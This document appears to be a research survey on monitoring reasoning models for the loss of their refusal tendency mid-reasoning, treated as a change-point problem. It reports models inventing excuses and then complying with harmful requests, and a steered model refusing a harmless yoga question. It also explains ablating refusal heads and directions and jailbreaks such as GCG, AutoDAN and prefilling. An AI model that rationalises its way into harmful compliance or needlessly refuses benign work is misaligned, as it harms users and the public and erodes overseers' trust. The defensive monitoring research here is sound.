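# Detecting the loss of refusal signals during AI reasoning as a change-point problem

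## Refusal in reasoning models and the problem of detecting its loss

Developers of language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or building weapons. Reasoning models are language models that write out working text before they answer. In some of these models, refusal fails during the working text. The model's internal state predicts a refusal early on but later stops predicting one, and the answer complies. Change-point detection is the branch of statistics that tries to identify when the process behind a stream of measurements changed. A monitor based on it would read a model's internal state during reasoning and raise an alarm when the tendency to refuse is lost. Nobody appears to have published a full test of such a monitor, but researchers have built most of the parts and have tried the statistics on related failures such as invented facts.

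Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, followed one failure sentence by sentence. They asked s1.1-7B, a small open reasoning model, how to create a website that promotes white supremacy and glorifies hate crimes. Its reasoning began with domain names, hosting and design, then noted that promoting hate is illegal in many places. The next sentences made excuses that were not in the prompt, including a mock website for education, a curious user, a story, and a student researching extremism. The answer first called such a site illegal and unethical, then gave a step-by-step guide. Over the sentences containing the excuses, an internal reading of compliance rose and a reading of how harmful the request appears fell.

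In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) built a score to measure refusal. In their curves for poorly aligned models, the score stays high through most of the reasoning on a harmful request, then drops sharply over the last few tokens. They call this pattern the refusal cliff, and a compliant answer tends to follow it. We can call any lasting fall of this sort erosion, whether sudden or slow, if the model should refuse the request.

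### The reasoning trace

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary chat model starts its answer right after the user's prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that the choice between "Sorry, I can't" and "Sure, I can" therefore has to happen at that boundary. A reasoning model first generates a reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, and special marker tokens separate the trace from the answer. The decision could happen at the start of the trace, anywhere inside it, or at the transition to the answer, so a check at one fixed position may come too early or too late.

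Reading a reasoning trace is often enough to monitor it, and in the white-supremacy case any attentive reader would have seen the excuses coming. But some harmful answers follow traces that look safe. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared traces with answers in seven reasoning models on two safety datasets and found this mismatch in 3 to 12% of samples, depending on the model and the dataset. Monitors that used the models' internal states caught only roughly 40% of these cases at a false-positive rate of 5%, but these were cases where the text of the trace looked safe.

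### Reading refusal from activations

The model first represents each token as a list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises in turn. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a small feed-forward network processes the result, and the layer adds both contributions to the list it received. A token's activation at a given layer is its list at that layer, a vector that typically holds several thousand numbers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a widely used open model, has 32 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 such vectors. Reading them takes little extra computation because the model already computes them to generate the next token.

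A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for some property. The linear kind is about as simple as a classifier gets:

P(refusal) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Adding b gives the total z, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps to a number between 0 and 1. For example, 3 becomes about 0.95, 0 becomes 0.5, and −3 becomes about 0.05. The refusal score is the resulting probability at one token or reasoning step.

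The probe's weights come from examples with known outcomes. Yin and colleagues used the last-layer activation at the final token of the reasoning, and counted a response as a refusal if a phrase like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" appeared in its first 32 tokens. The resulting probe classified more than 95% of the validation examples correctly. However, all the refusals came from a set of harmful prompts and all the compliant answers from ordinary harmless ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only harmful subject matter. The score drops while the request stays the same, which suggests but doesn't prove that it tracks something more. Training also used only final-token activations, so the probe's scores in the middle of a trace are to some degree an extrapolation.

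The other common way to get a signal is to measure activations along a refusal direction. The idea goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group at the same layer and token position, and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

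They did this for every layer and for each of the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best. Erasing the component along r from the activations made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body. The effect held in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

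To use the direction as a measuring stick, one projects an activation on it:

projection = h·r / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. The result is a single number that says how far the activation reaches in the direction of refusal. It is a close relative of the probe's score, since both come down to a dot product with a fixed vector. Training chooses the probe's vector so as to separate the two groups as well as possible, whereas r simply joins their averages. A projection also has no built-in scale and is not a probability. Yong and Bach divided theirs by the combined length of the direction vectors from all layers, so that they could compare one layer with another. Their compliance and perceived-harmfulness directions turned out to be nearly unrelated (a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). So a request can go on registering as harmful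 while the readiness to help with it rises, and it matters a good deal which of the two a monitor reads.

It is less clear whether one direction is enough for a reasoning model. Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted refusal directions from four open reasoning models, this time subtracting the average activation over prompts that drew compliance from the average over prompts that drew refusal. Erasing the direction raised harmful compliance, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically reduced performance on benign reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30%. Refusal seems harder to separate from other abilities in these models. This is less of a problem for a monitor than for someone trying to switch refusal off, because a refusal signal, whether a probe score or a projection, only has to predict what the model will do.

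### The change-point problem

Measuring a refusal signal at every token of a reasoning trace produces a series of scores, which the detector receives one at a time. After each score, the detector must either raise an alarm or wait for the next one, based only on the scores it has received so far.

Detecting the loss of refusal would be trivial if the scores were steady, but they fluctuate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trace gives scores of 0.91, 0.88, 0.93, 0.52 and 0.90. The dip is probably noise. If the scores are instead 0.91, 0.88, 0.55, 0.49 and 0.52, something has more likely changed. The difficulty is choosing how many low scores should trigger an alarm, since waiting for another one makes the alarm more reliable but delays it.

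In a change-point problem, the scores follow one distribution until an unknown moment, the change point, and another from then on. A detection rule should raise an alarm soon after the change and rarely raise one when there has been no change. The detection delay is the number of tokens or steps between the change and the alarm, and making a rule more sensitive to shorten this delay also causes more false alarms. Factories have long used these methods for quality control. The classic rule, CUSUM, adds up evidence for a change until the total reaches a threshold. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this formulation to language models that start making things up in the middle of an answer, and the erosion of refusal has the same structure.

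The outline leaves out two cases. Some models may comply with a harmful request without the refusal signal ever having been high, so there is no change to detect. The signal can also fall for a good reason. "How to kill a Python process?" is a harmless programming question, but the word "kill" might raise the refusal signal at first, and the signal would then rightly fall a few sentences into the trace. The scores could look much like those from a trace in which a model moves from refusing to help a thief to helping. A change detector registers only the fall, so a separate method is needed to determine whether the request warranted a refusal.

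### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Researchers usually evaluate monitors as classifiers. They report accuracy (the share of tokens or responses labeled correctly) or AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one). Neither metric depends on when the monitor raises an alarm.

In a trace of 1,000 tokens where refusal is lost after token 900, a detector that never raises an alarm labels 90% of the tokens correctly. A detector that stays silent through token 990 and flags the last ten scores 91%, but its alarm comes when the reasoning is almost over. A detector that flags every token after the loss, along with 90 tokens scattered before it, also scores 91%, but its first alarm is false. Accuracy therefore barely distinguishes the three detectors, even though they differ greatly in when they raise an alarm.

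*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening in practice with a different failure, in which a model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Only a few percent of responses do this, so a monitor that never fires is highly accurate. A rule that only checks whether a response has hit the length limit reaches an almost perfect AUROC, although by then the whole token budget is gone. In one model, probes trained at every layer all had an AUROC above 0.96, yet the best layer's probe flagged seven times as much of the 256-token stretch just before the loop as the worst layer's did. The size of that gap may not carry over to refusal, but AUROC's insensitivity to timing does, because it is computed from each response's highest score, wherever in the response that score occurs.

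### What an alarm could trigger

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop generating. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a system for running probes on live models in which a probe can abort a request before the next token. In *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), a second language model reads the text of each reasoning step as it arrives and sends an interrupt if the step looks unsafe. The system can then return a standard refusal instead of an answer. This approach is easy to implement, but every false alarm denies a legitimate user an answer.

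A milder response to an alarm is to run a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's jailbreak defence, in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. Because a flag at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, that stage can tolerate many more false alarms; in one version it passed on about 10% of traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, where a lightweight layer threw out most of the negatives. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), on AI agents that leak confidential information, proposes two thresholds for the same probe, a lenient one that calls in a reviewer and a strict one that halts the agent. The reviewer should have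 different information from the probe, since checking the same input again added little.

So the tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what the alarm does, and a probe with excellent scores may still make a poor alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) distinguishes what a probe can detect from whether a fixed alarm rule meets an operator's limits on risk and usefulness.

An alarm could also trigger an attempt to restore the refusal. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" into the trace and lets the model continue. "Wait, think again", which doesn't mention safety, mostly failed to redirect harmful traces. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, edit an activation instead. A linear gate reads the third token of the trace and, if the request looks harmful, adds a learned vector to the activation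 once. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of fully safe outputs on 273 harmful prompts from 29% to 82% and barely changed how often the model refused benign requests.

Detection delay can make a correction less effective. Zhang and colleagues got much larger gains from edits at the second to sixth tokens than at the seventh to ninth, using the same vector at the same size. A detector that needs to sum evidence over dozens of tokens would miss that window entirely. Late correction can still work, since Yong and Bach recovered refusals by steering s1.1-7B right after an excuse-making sentence, well into the trace, but they steered every layer to do it. If the system only needs to refuse, it can discard the trace and decline at any point before the answer starts to reach the user.

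## How the refusal signal changes during reasoning

How much warning a detector can give depends on where in the trace the refusal signal falls. Researchers studying more than a dozen open models have placed that point at the very end of the reasoning, at its first token, in between, and before the reasoning starts. Differences between models explain only part of this disagreement, because several of the conflicting results come from the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama-8B). DeepSeek made it by distillation, training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on about 800,000 samples from its much larger reasoning model, R1.

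### A drop in the last few tokens

Yin and colleagues applied their probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and rescaled token positions in each sequence to run from 0 to 100. On harmful requests, the refusal score climbs gradually to a plateau, then falls sharply within the few template tokens that close the trace. This drop is the refusal cliff. The plateau is about as high as in well-aligned models of the same family. R1-Llama-8B and the related R1-Distill-Qwen-7B both have the cliff, and it is steeper in their deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which do better on safety benchmarks, have little or no cliff, and scores in such models may even rise as the reasoning ends.

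The closing tokens are the same in every trace, yet the score collapses only on harmful requests, so the cause must lie in earlier text. Attention heads, which run in parallel within each layer, carry information from that text to the closing tokens. To measure each head's effect at the cliff, Yin and colleagues set the other heads in its layer to zero and passed the remaining output to the probe. They found a small number of heads, scattered through the deeper layers, that strongly lower the refusal score, and named them refusal suppression heads.

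Switching off the worst 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers in the two R1 distillations from 19 to 38%, depending on the model and the benchmark, to below 10%. With 10% switched off, the refusal score at the last token more than doubled. These results support a causal role for the heads, but the method is imprecise. One head can serve several functions, the rest of the model can partly compensate for a missing head, and switching off too many can make the generated text incoherent.

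The cliff also depends on the reasoning before it. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, the cliff shrank and refusals became more common. Something seems to build up during the trace that affects the score only at the end. This is awkward for a monitor, because the signal looks normal until a few tokens before the answer. But the template fixes in advance where the drop occurs, so a single check at the closing tokens might catch it.

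### A decline with length

Refusal may also fade gradually: in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), the refusal component in a model's later layers shrinks as benign reasoning grows longer.

Some behavioural evidence points the same way. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) capped the reasoning of three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model at lengths from 1,024 tokens down to single digits. On StrongReject, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests, harmful answers became steadily rarer as the cap tightened and were rarest with no reasoning. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise their intent, the rate of harmful answers stayed high between 1,024 and 32 tokens and fell only when almost no reasoning was left.

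But length alone is probably not the cause. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests that put the extra text in the prompt instead of the trace. When the harmful request appeared word for word in the prompt, models behaved safely in 100% of cases with no extra text and 95% with 64,000 tokens of it. When they had to piece the request together from fragments, they behaved safely in 55% of cases with no extra text and 42% with 64,000 tokens. The content of a trace may therefore matter more than its length.

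### A drop at the first token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, put the loss at the opposite end of the trace. They compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same family, for example R1-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the chat model they identified the attention heads most involved in refusal, and from what these heads contribute they derived one refusal direction v for each layer. The signal at token t is the average projection over all L layers:

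S(t) = (1/L) · Σ h(l,t)·v(l)

While the two models process a harmful prompt, their signals stay fairly close. At the first generated token the chat model's signal remains high and the reasoning model's plunges. Yang, Yu and colleagues call this onset refusal collapse. To measure it, they took the gap between the two models,

G(t) = S(t) in the chat model − S(t) in the reasoning model

and divided its growth from the last prompt token to the first generated one by the average size of the four readings involved. Over 100 harmful prompts per pair, the result was 189% for the Llama pair, 100% for a pair of 14-billion-parameter Qwen models and only 20% for a pair of 7-billion-parameter ones. The smaller Qwen pair is a looser match, because DeepSeek built that reasoning model on a mathematics version of Qwen2.5.

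The state at this one token strongly influences what follows. When Yang, Yu and colleagues forced R1-Llama-8B to start its reasoning with the word "Safety", harmful answers on StrongReject fell from 37% to 4%. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B they fell from 49% to 20%. Adding the refusal direction to the activations at that token, instead of forcing a word, lowered the rates to 7% and 15%, respectively.

It is less clear that the drop marks a loss of refusal. The vast majority of responses from these two models begin with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that end in a refusal. In the deeper layers, such words overtake candidates like "Sorry" whether or not the trace ends in a refusal. R1-Llama-8B's signal also drops at the first token on harmless prompts. The drop may therefore largely reflect how these models start to reason. An alarm triggered by it would probably go off on many traces that end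 in a refusal.

### An outcome that is mostly settled early

There may usually be little refusal signal left to lose once reasoning is under way. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on thousands of harmful prompts and harmless but suspicious-looking ones. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. They then tested whether a linear probe could predict the vote from the last-layer activation at the first token of the reasoning trace.

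The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. Pooling harmful and harmless prompts raised this to between 0.90 and 0.97, presumably because the probe could then also use the difference in subject matter. A control given only the word at that position did little better than chance, so the information is in the activation, not the choice of word. Probes at earlier positions in the prompt predicted the outcome weakly, but performance jumped at the last few positions.

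Next, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If a share q of those answers are refusals, then

4q(1 − q)

expresses how undecided the outcome is. It equals 1 for an even split and 0 if all eight agree. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut in all four models, which is roughly the value for answers that come out the same way 95% of the time.

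This is good evidence that the model's answer is rarely uncertain at a given cut, but weaker evidence that the outcome never changes between cuts. The measure compares answers from the same cut, so a trace that would yield eight refusals at 20% and eight harmful answers at 100% scores zero both times, even though an erosion detector should catch it. Other results in the paper suggest that such reversals happen in a minority of cases. Turning reasoning on changed the majority outcome for 3 to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. In three of the models, allowing more of the reasoning tended to increase compliance on both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more.

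When the text of a reasoning trace switches between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, the switch usually has no significant effect on the answer. Ri and colleagues had three large language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once. To test whether a switch affected the answer, they sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of switches made no significant difference, and about three quarters of them came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed.

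The switches that mattered averaged 0.09 to 0.19 per trace, or about one every five to eleven traces. That count includes switches towards refusal and switches on harmless prompts, so harmful switches are rarer. It also leaves out any weakening of the refusal signal that doesn't show in the text. Still, it gives a rough idea of how rarely a detector would have something to find, and false alarms are a bigger problem when events are rare.

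### Locating the decision by resampling

Yamaguchi and colleagues used a similar idea to find the sentence at which the outcome is decided. They first generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each trace, then scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 1. Compliance often varied between answers to the same prompt, but much less between answers from the same trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003. The trace therefore influences the outcome, at least for prompts where the outcome varies.

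The researchers then picked 32 prompts on which the model's traces disagreed with each other but each trace led to a consistent answer. They cut each trace after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times from each point. The more the ten scores vary, the less settled the answer is at that point. Because the model also rewrites the remaining reasoning, this method captures later changes that would be missed by making it answer immediately.

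In R1-Llama-8B, the spread fell sharply at the start, often after a single sentence. One prompt asked how to commit identity theft with stolen credit cards. Traces that opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" scored 0.00 over 15 runs, while those that opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" scored 0.98. Both openings restate the request, but the second treats it as the model's own task. The same two openings scored 0.13 and 1.00 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher.

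In GPT-OSS-20B the spread shrank more gradually, and individual traces also moved gradually from one outcome to the other. OpenAI trained this model to reason about its safety rules, whereas the documentation of the R1 distillations mentions no safety training. That might explain the contrast, but the two models also differ in size, and the sample contains only prompts chosen for their disagreement, so we can't use it to estimate how common gradual decisions are.

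A probe can predict the outcome from the first token even though the outcome depends on the first sentence. The activation at the first token depends only on the prompt and that token. If two traces for the same prompt both start with "Okay", a first-token probe gives them identical scores, even if only one ends in a refusal. Ri and colleagues trained their probe on one trace per prompt, so its AUROC mainly reflects how well it distinguishes between prompts. For prompts that could go either way, the information needed to predict the outcome appears after the first token.

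### Shifts in the middle of the trace

The excuses in s1.1-7B are the clearest example of a change well into the reasoning, but the model had lost much of its refusal before it began writing. Yong and Bach projected activations at the last token of the prompt on their compliance direction. The projection was strongly positive in s1.1-7B and strongly negative in the Qwen chat model its developers started from. The extra training, on about 1,000 reasoning problems with no harmful content, had already shifted the model toward compliance. Compliance then rose further from sentence to sentence during the reasoning, though the published curve covers only one trace.

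Excuses don't explain all the failures either. The tested reasoning models gave harmful answers to 60 to 95% of StrongReject requests, compared with less than 5% for the models they were derived from. Only 20 to 60% of those harmful answers followed a trace with at least one excuse. The text of the other traces may contain no turning point.

Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because in more than 85% of the traces with excuses, the model also stated correctly in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports a similar split in a medical language model, using a method that describes the model's internal state in words at each token. Signs of concern about safety appeared while the model was still processing the request for 11 of 14 harmful requests that it refused and none of 20 harmless ones. The same signs appeared for the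 six harmful requests that it complied with. Signs of an intention to refuse appeared mostly after the model had begun to answer, and never appeared in those six cases. The numbers are small, but they suggest that concern is present early in both groups and that refusal is a separate step, which can fail to happen without any earlier signal being lost.

### Harmful intent that becomes clearer

An internal reading of harm can also grow as a failure unfolds. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, studied prompts that disguise a harmful request. They used ordinary chat models, so the text they monitored was the answer itself. For each model they estimated where the activations for benign instructions typically lie, and where those for openly malicious instructions lie. At each generated token they computed

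risk = distance from the benign centre − distance from the malicious centre

with distances that allow for how widely each group spreads. At the end of a disguised prompt, the activations often overlap with the benign group. As the answer gets down to specifics, they drift towards the malicious one. In Llama-2-7B the average curve took more than 37 tokens to cross the danger threshold, while in Vicuna-7B it crossed almost immediately.

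This is the reverse of s1.1-7B, where the reading of harmfulness fell as the excuses accumulated. The requests probably explain the difference. An open request for hate propaganda looks harmful from the start and the excuses make it seem less so, whereas a disguised request looks harmless until the answer reveals the harm. A monitor could watch for a fall or a rise, but a rise tracks the content of the text and doesn't directly show whether the model is still inclined to refuse.

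### Refusal in the activations and in the text

The reasoning trace itself affects refusal, because the model attends to everything it has already written. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the trace's effect from that of the activations in R1-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses, steered its activations away from the refusal direction, and varied what happened to the trace. The table shows the share of requests the model complied with at the layer where steering worked best.

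| Steering | Reasoning trace | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Direction taken from the end of the prompt | Original | 39% |
| Direction taken from the end of the trace | Original | 43% |
| Direction taken from the end of the prompt | Removed | 70% |
| Direction taken from the end of the prompt | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from a steered run | 48% |

Steering failed to stop the model from refusing more than half of the requests when the original trace was kept. The model also refused about half when it was given a compliant trace without steering. Combining the two removed refusal almost completely. A monitor could therefore detect a real fall in the refusal signal on a trace that still ends in refusal, because the earlier text keeps the model refusing. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens without intervention, since steering may differ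 from whatever causes the signal to erode naturally.

A reasoning trace can strengthen or weaken refusal, depending on its content. The 70% figure seems to conflict with the evidence that less reasoning makes models safer mostly because the experiments used different requests. In the experiment behind the 70% figure, the model normally refused every request, so its traces supported refusal and removing them took that support away. In the tests with shortened reasoning, many of the full-length traces led to harmful answers. Some of the 70% might come from removing the trace alone, because the comparison lacks a run with neither steering nor a trace.

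### Can the findings be reconciled?

Some of the conflicts disappear on a closer look at what each study measured. The plateau found by Yin and colleagues is a matter of height: the score on harmful requests is high for much of the trace. Ri and colleagues also measured separation, meaning how far apart the activations of the two outcomes lie:

J(t) = (distance between the average activations for refusal and compliance)² / variance within the two groups

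In nine models, including R1-Llama-8B, J is high at the first token, drops through the body of the trace and recovers at the end, a pattern called the refusal valley. A high plateau and a valley can coexist if, in the middle of a trace, the score is high on harmful requests whether the model ends up refusing or complying. The score would then mostly reflect that the request is harmful, and would indicate the outcome only near the end. Neither paper tests this explanation directly, but it fits the medical results and the mix of prompts that Yin and colleagues used to train their probe.

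The refusal signal can drop at the first token in every trace while a probe at that token still predicts outcomes well, because the differences between traces can remain. For example, if one trace's signal falls from 9 to 4 in invented units and another's falls from 7 to 2, the first is still 2 units higher.

The early collapse and the plateau are harder to reconcile, since R1-Llama-8B shows both. One possible reason is that the signals differ. Yang, Yu and colleagues averaged projections over all layers, using directions taken from a chat model. Yin and colleagues used the last layer of the reasoning model, and their probe is more reliable at the cliff than on the plateau. Probes trained on unfinished reasoning would be a fairer test. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) describes a suitable set-up, in which a linear probe is given a fixed number of reasoning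 steps and trained to predict how safe the answer would be a given number of steps later. Another possible reason is the rescaled axis. On a 0-to-100 scale, each point of a 2,000-token sequence covers 20 tokens, which could hide a brief dip at the first token.

Averaging can also make sudden drops look gradual. Suppose the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in a single step in each of 100 traces, but at different positions spread evenly from start to finish. Their average is a straight line sloping gently down, although no individual trace declines gradually. A sudden change stays sharp in an average only where all the traces line up, which is at the first token and in the closing template. Researchers have reported sudden drops in those same two places. Sudden drops in the middle could be just as common but would look like a slow decline when averaged. The slow average drift in Llama-2-7B could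 have the same origin. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception because its gradual changes also appear in individual traces, though the published examples come from only three prompts.

A change-point detector depends on how the refusal signal changes within an individual trace. Recording the signal at each token and resampling outcomes from the same prefixes would show whether the signal falls before, at or after the point where the answer changes. The studies so far have done only one or the other. Yamaguchi and colleagues located the decision without recording activations along the way. Yin and colleagues recorded the signal without resampling, as did Yang, Yu and colleagues.

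## Turning activations into a stream of scores

A change detector works on a series of single numbers, so each activation, which has thousands of entries, has to be reduced to one score. This means choosing a layer, a set of weights, a scale and a way of combining tokens. A poor choice can produce scores that barely change when a model stops leaning towards refusal, or that fall for unrelated reasons.

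### Layer, weights and scale

Yin and colleagues read the last layer, which feeds directly into the choice of the next token. Just after the closing template, the next token begins the answer, so the activation should reflect whether "Sorry" or "Sure" comes next. In the middle of a trace, the next token may be "the" or a comma, and the last layer may have much less to do with refusal, so a middle layer could be a better choice there. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tried probes at each layer of two Qwen3 models to predict whether a maths answer would be correct, and settled on layers 23 and 24 of 36.

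Chrabąszcz and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer by attaching a small neural network to every second layer, starting about a quarter of the way up in the smaller models, and learning how much weight to give each one. The combined probe did as well as the best single layer or slightly better, but it has 46 to 86 million parameters, compared with a few thousand for a linear probe.

The choice of weights also affects detection. Hu, Wang and colleagues (*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, 2026) tested several detectors of harmful prompts, setting each threshold to produce 10% false positives on XSTest, a benchmark made up mostly of harmless prompts that look suspicious. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a direction computed from group averages at the last prompt token caught only 13% of plainly harmful requests, while a trained linear probe caught 93%. Their AUROCs on XSTest were similar, at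 0.90 and 0.95, so much of the gap seems to come from a threshold that didn't transfer to a different set of prompts.

A probe can output either a probability or a logit, the value that the sigmoid converts into that probability. If the logit falls by 4, the probability drops only from 0.9997 to 0.98 when the logit starts at 8, but from 0.88 to 0.12 when it starts at 2. Logits therefore show early weakening that is barely visible in probabilities. Contributions also add up on the logit scale, which is why Yin and colleagues dropped the sigmoid when they traced the effect of single attention heads. However, logits have no upper or lower limit, so one unusual token can dominate a sum over tokens.

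### From tokens to steps

Scores from single tokens are noisy. In the reasoning traces that Chrabąszcz and colleagues studied, the probability of a harmful answer moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. They compared scoring only the last token with average and max pooling over all tokens so far. Averaged over seven models and four kinds of training data, the AUROC was 0.72 for the last token, 0.91 for average pooling and 0.93 for max pooling.

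Their version of max pooling works on the activations before it produces a score:

u(t) = largest value of φ(h(i)) over all tokens i up to t, taken separately for each entry

s(t) = w·u(t) + b

Here φ is the small network, which turns each activation h(i) into a shorter vector. The entries of u can only grow, but the score s can still fall because some weights in w are negative.

Pooling over all tokens so far is poorly suited to detecting a change, because old tokens keep influencing the score. Suppose a refusal score is 0.9 for 900 tokens and 0.1 for the next 100. The running average at the end is 0.82, only slightly lower than before the drop, whereas an average of the latest 50 tokens would have reached 0.1 after 50 low-scoring tokens. Max pooling has a similar problem. Early evidence of refusal stays in u, and the score falls only if later tokens exceed the previous maximum in entries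 with negative weights. A short moving window seems more suitable, but the published comparison covers only single tokens and whole prefixes.

Some of the last-token noise may also come from the training data. Probes trained on conversations pasted into a fixed template averaged a last-token AUROC of about 0.71, compared with 0.86 for probes trained on the models' own traces. Pooling mattered less when the training text resembled the text the probe later scored.

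One can also score whole sentences or longer steps. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* takes one activation per sentence, at its last token. Subhnil and colleagues merged paragraphs until each step had at least 400 tokens, so a 1,000-token trace has at most two full steps. Long steps reduce noise but set a minimum detection delay. They could also hide a refusal cliff, which lasts only a few tokens. Overlapping windows avoid the long wait, but neighbouring scores then share most of their tokens and are strongly autocorrelated.

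### Using the shape of the whole curve

A curve of scores contains more information than its last value. Chrabąszcz and colleagues call such a curve a probe trajectory and summarised it with six groups of features:

- overall statistics, such as the mean, the maximum and the last value
- trends, including the largest drop from a running peak
- averages over each third of the trace
- jumps where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins
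- peaks, and how long the score stays high
- the position of the maximum, and ratios between reasoning and prompt

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicted whether the answer would be harmful. Probes trained on each of four safety datasets were tested on all four, which gave 112 combinations across seven models. The baseline was a static probe, which used only the final pooled score. The trajectory features improved on it in all 34 combinations where its AUROC was below 0.70, adding 0.217 on average. For a Gemma model on the Aegis dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.31, which is worse than guessing, to 0.80. The features added little or nothing where the static probe already did well, as on the ToxicChat dataset.

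The shape of the curve explains only part of the improvement. The probe learned from template text, and the random forest added a second round of training on more relevant labels, drawn from the models' actual behaviour. Choosing the 34 weakest cases also leaves the most room for improvement.

The most useful features for harmfulness described where the curve ended, such as its last value and the ratio of that value to the maximum. Two groups of features gave nearly all the benefit. For mathematical errors, the ten most useful features were completely different and mostly measured how erratic the curve was. A detector tuned on maths errors may therefore be a poor guide to building one for refusal.

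Many of these features need the finished trace, so the method is closer to a final check than to an alarm. It can run on a partial trace, but its AUROC rises gradually as more of the reasoning is included and levels off after about 1,000 tokens. The scores measure expected harm rather than refusal.

### Refusal patterns in earlier tokens

Hu and colleagues looked for refusal signals before the end of the prompt. They ran a chat model on pairs such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", copied activations from the first run into the second, and checked whether the model refused to help with the cake. Copying worked best at the token right after the harmful word, in the middle layers. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the best copy at that position caused a refusal in more than 60% of pairs, compared with about 30% at the final token.

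This suggests a way to catch jailbreaks that add text after a harmful request. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the added text can't change the activations at the request's tokens. An attack may suppress the refusal signal at the last token while the earlier pattern persists. Hu and colleagues built SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator) to find that pattern. SALO stacks every prompt token's activations from about eleven middle layers into a grid of layers by tokens. Small learned filters slide over the grid, each covering three layers and two, three or five tokens. SALO keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the prompt, and a linear classifier combines these maxima into one score.

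The training set had about 5,500 prompts, with known jailbreaks filtered out. The table shows the share of attacks detected at the threshold set on XSTest. GCG appends an optimised string of tokens to the request, AutoDAN wraps it in natural-sounding text, and prefilling forces the answer to begin with agreement.

| Model | Detector | GCG | AutoDAN | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Linear probe | 83% | 99% | 97% |
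| Qwen2.5-7B | SALO | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | Linear probe | 71% | 32% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | SALO | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe | 64% | 99% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SALO | 85% | 100% | 99% |

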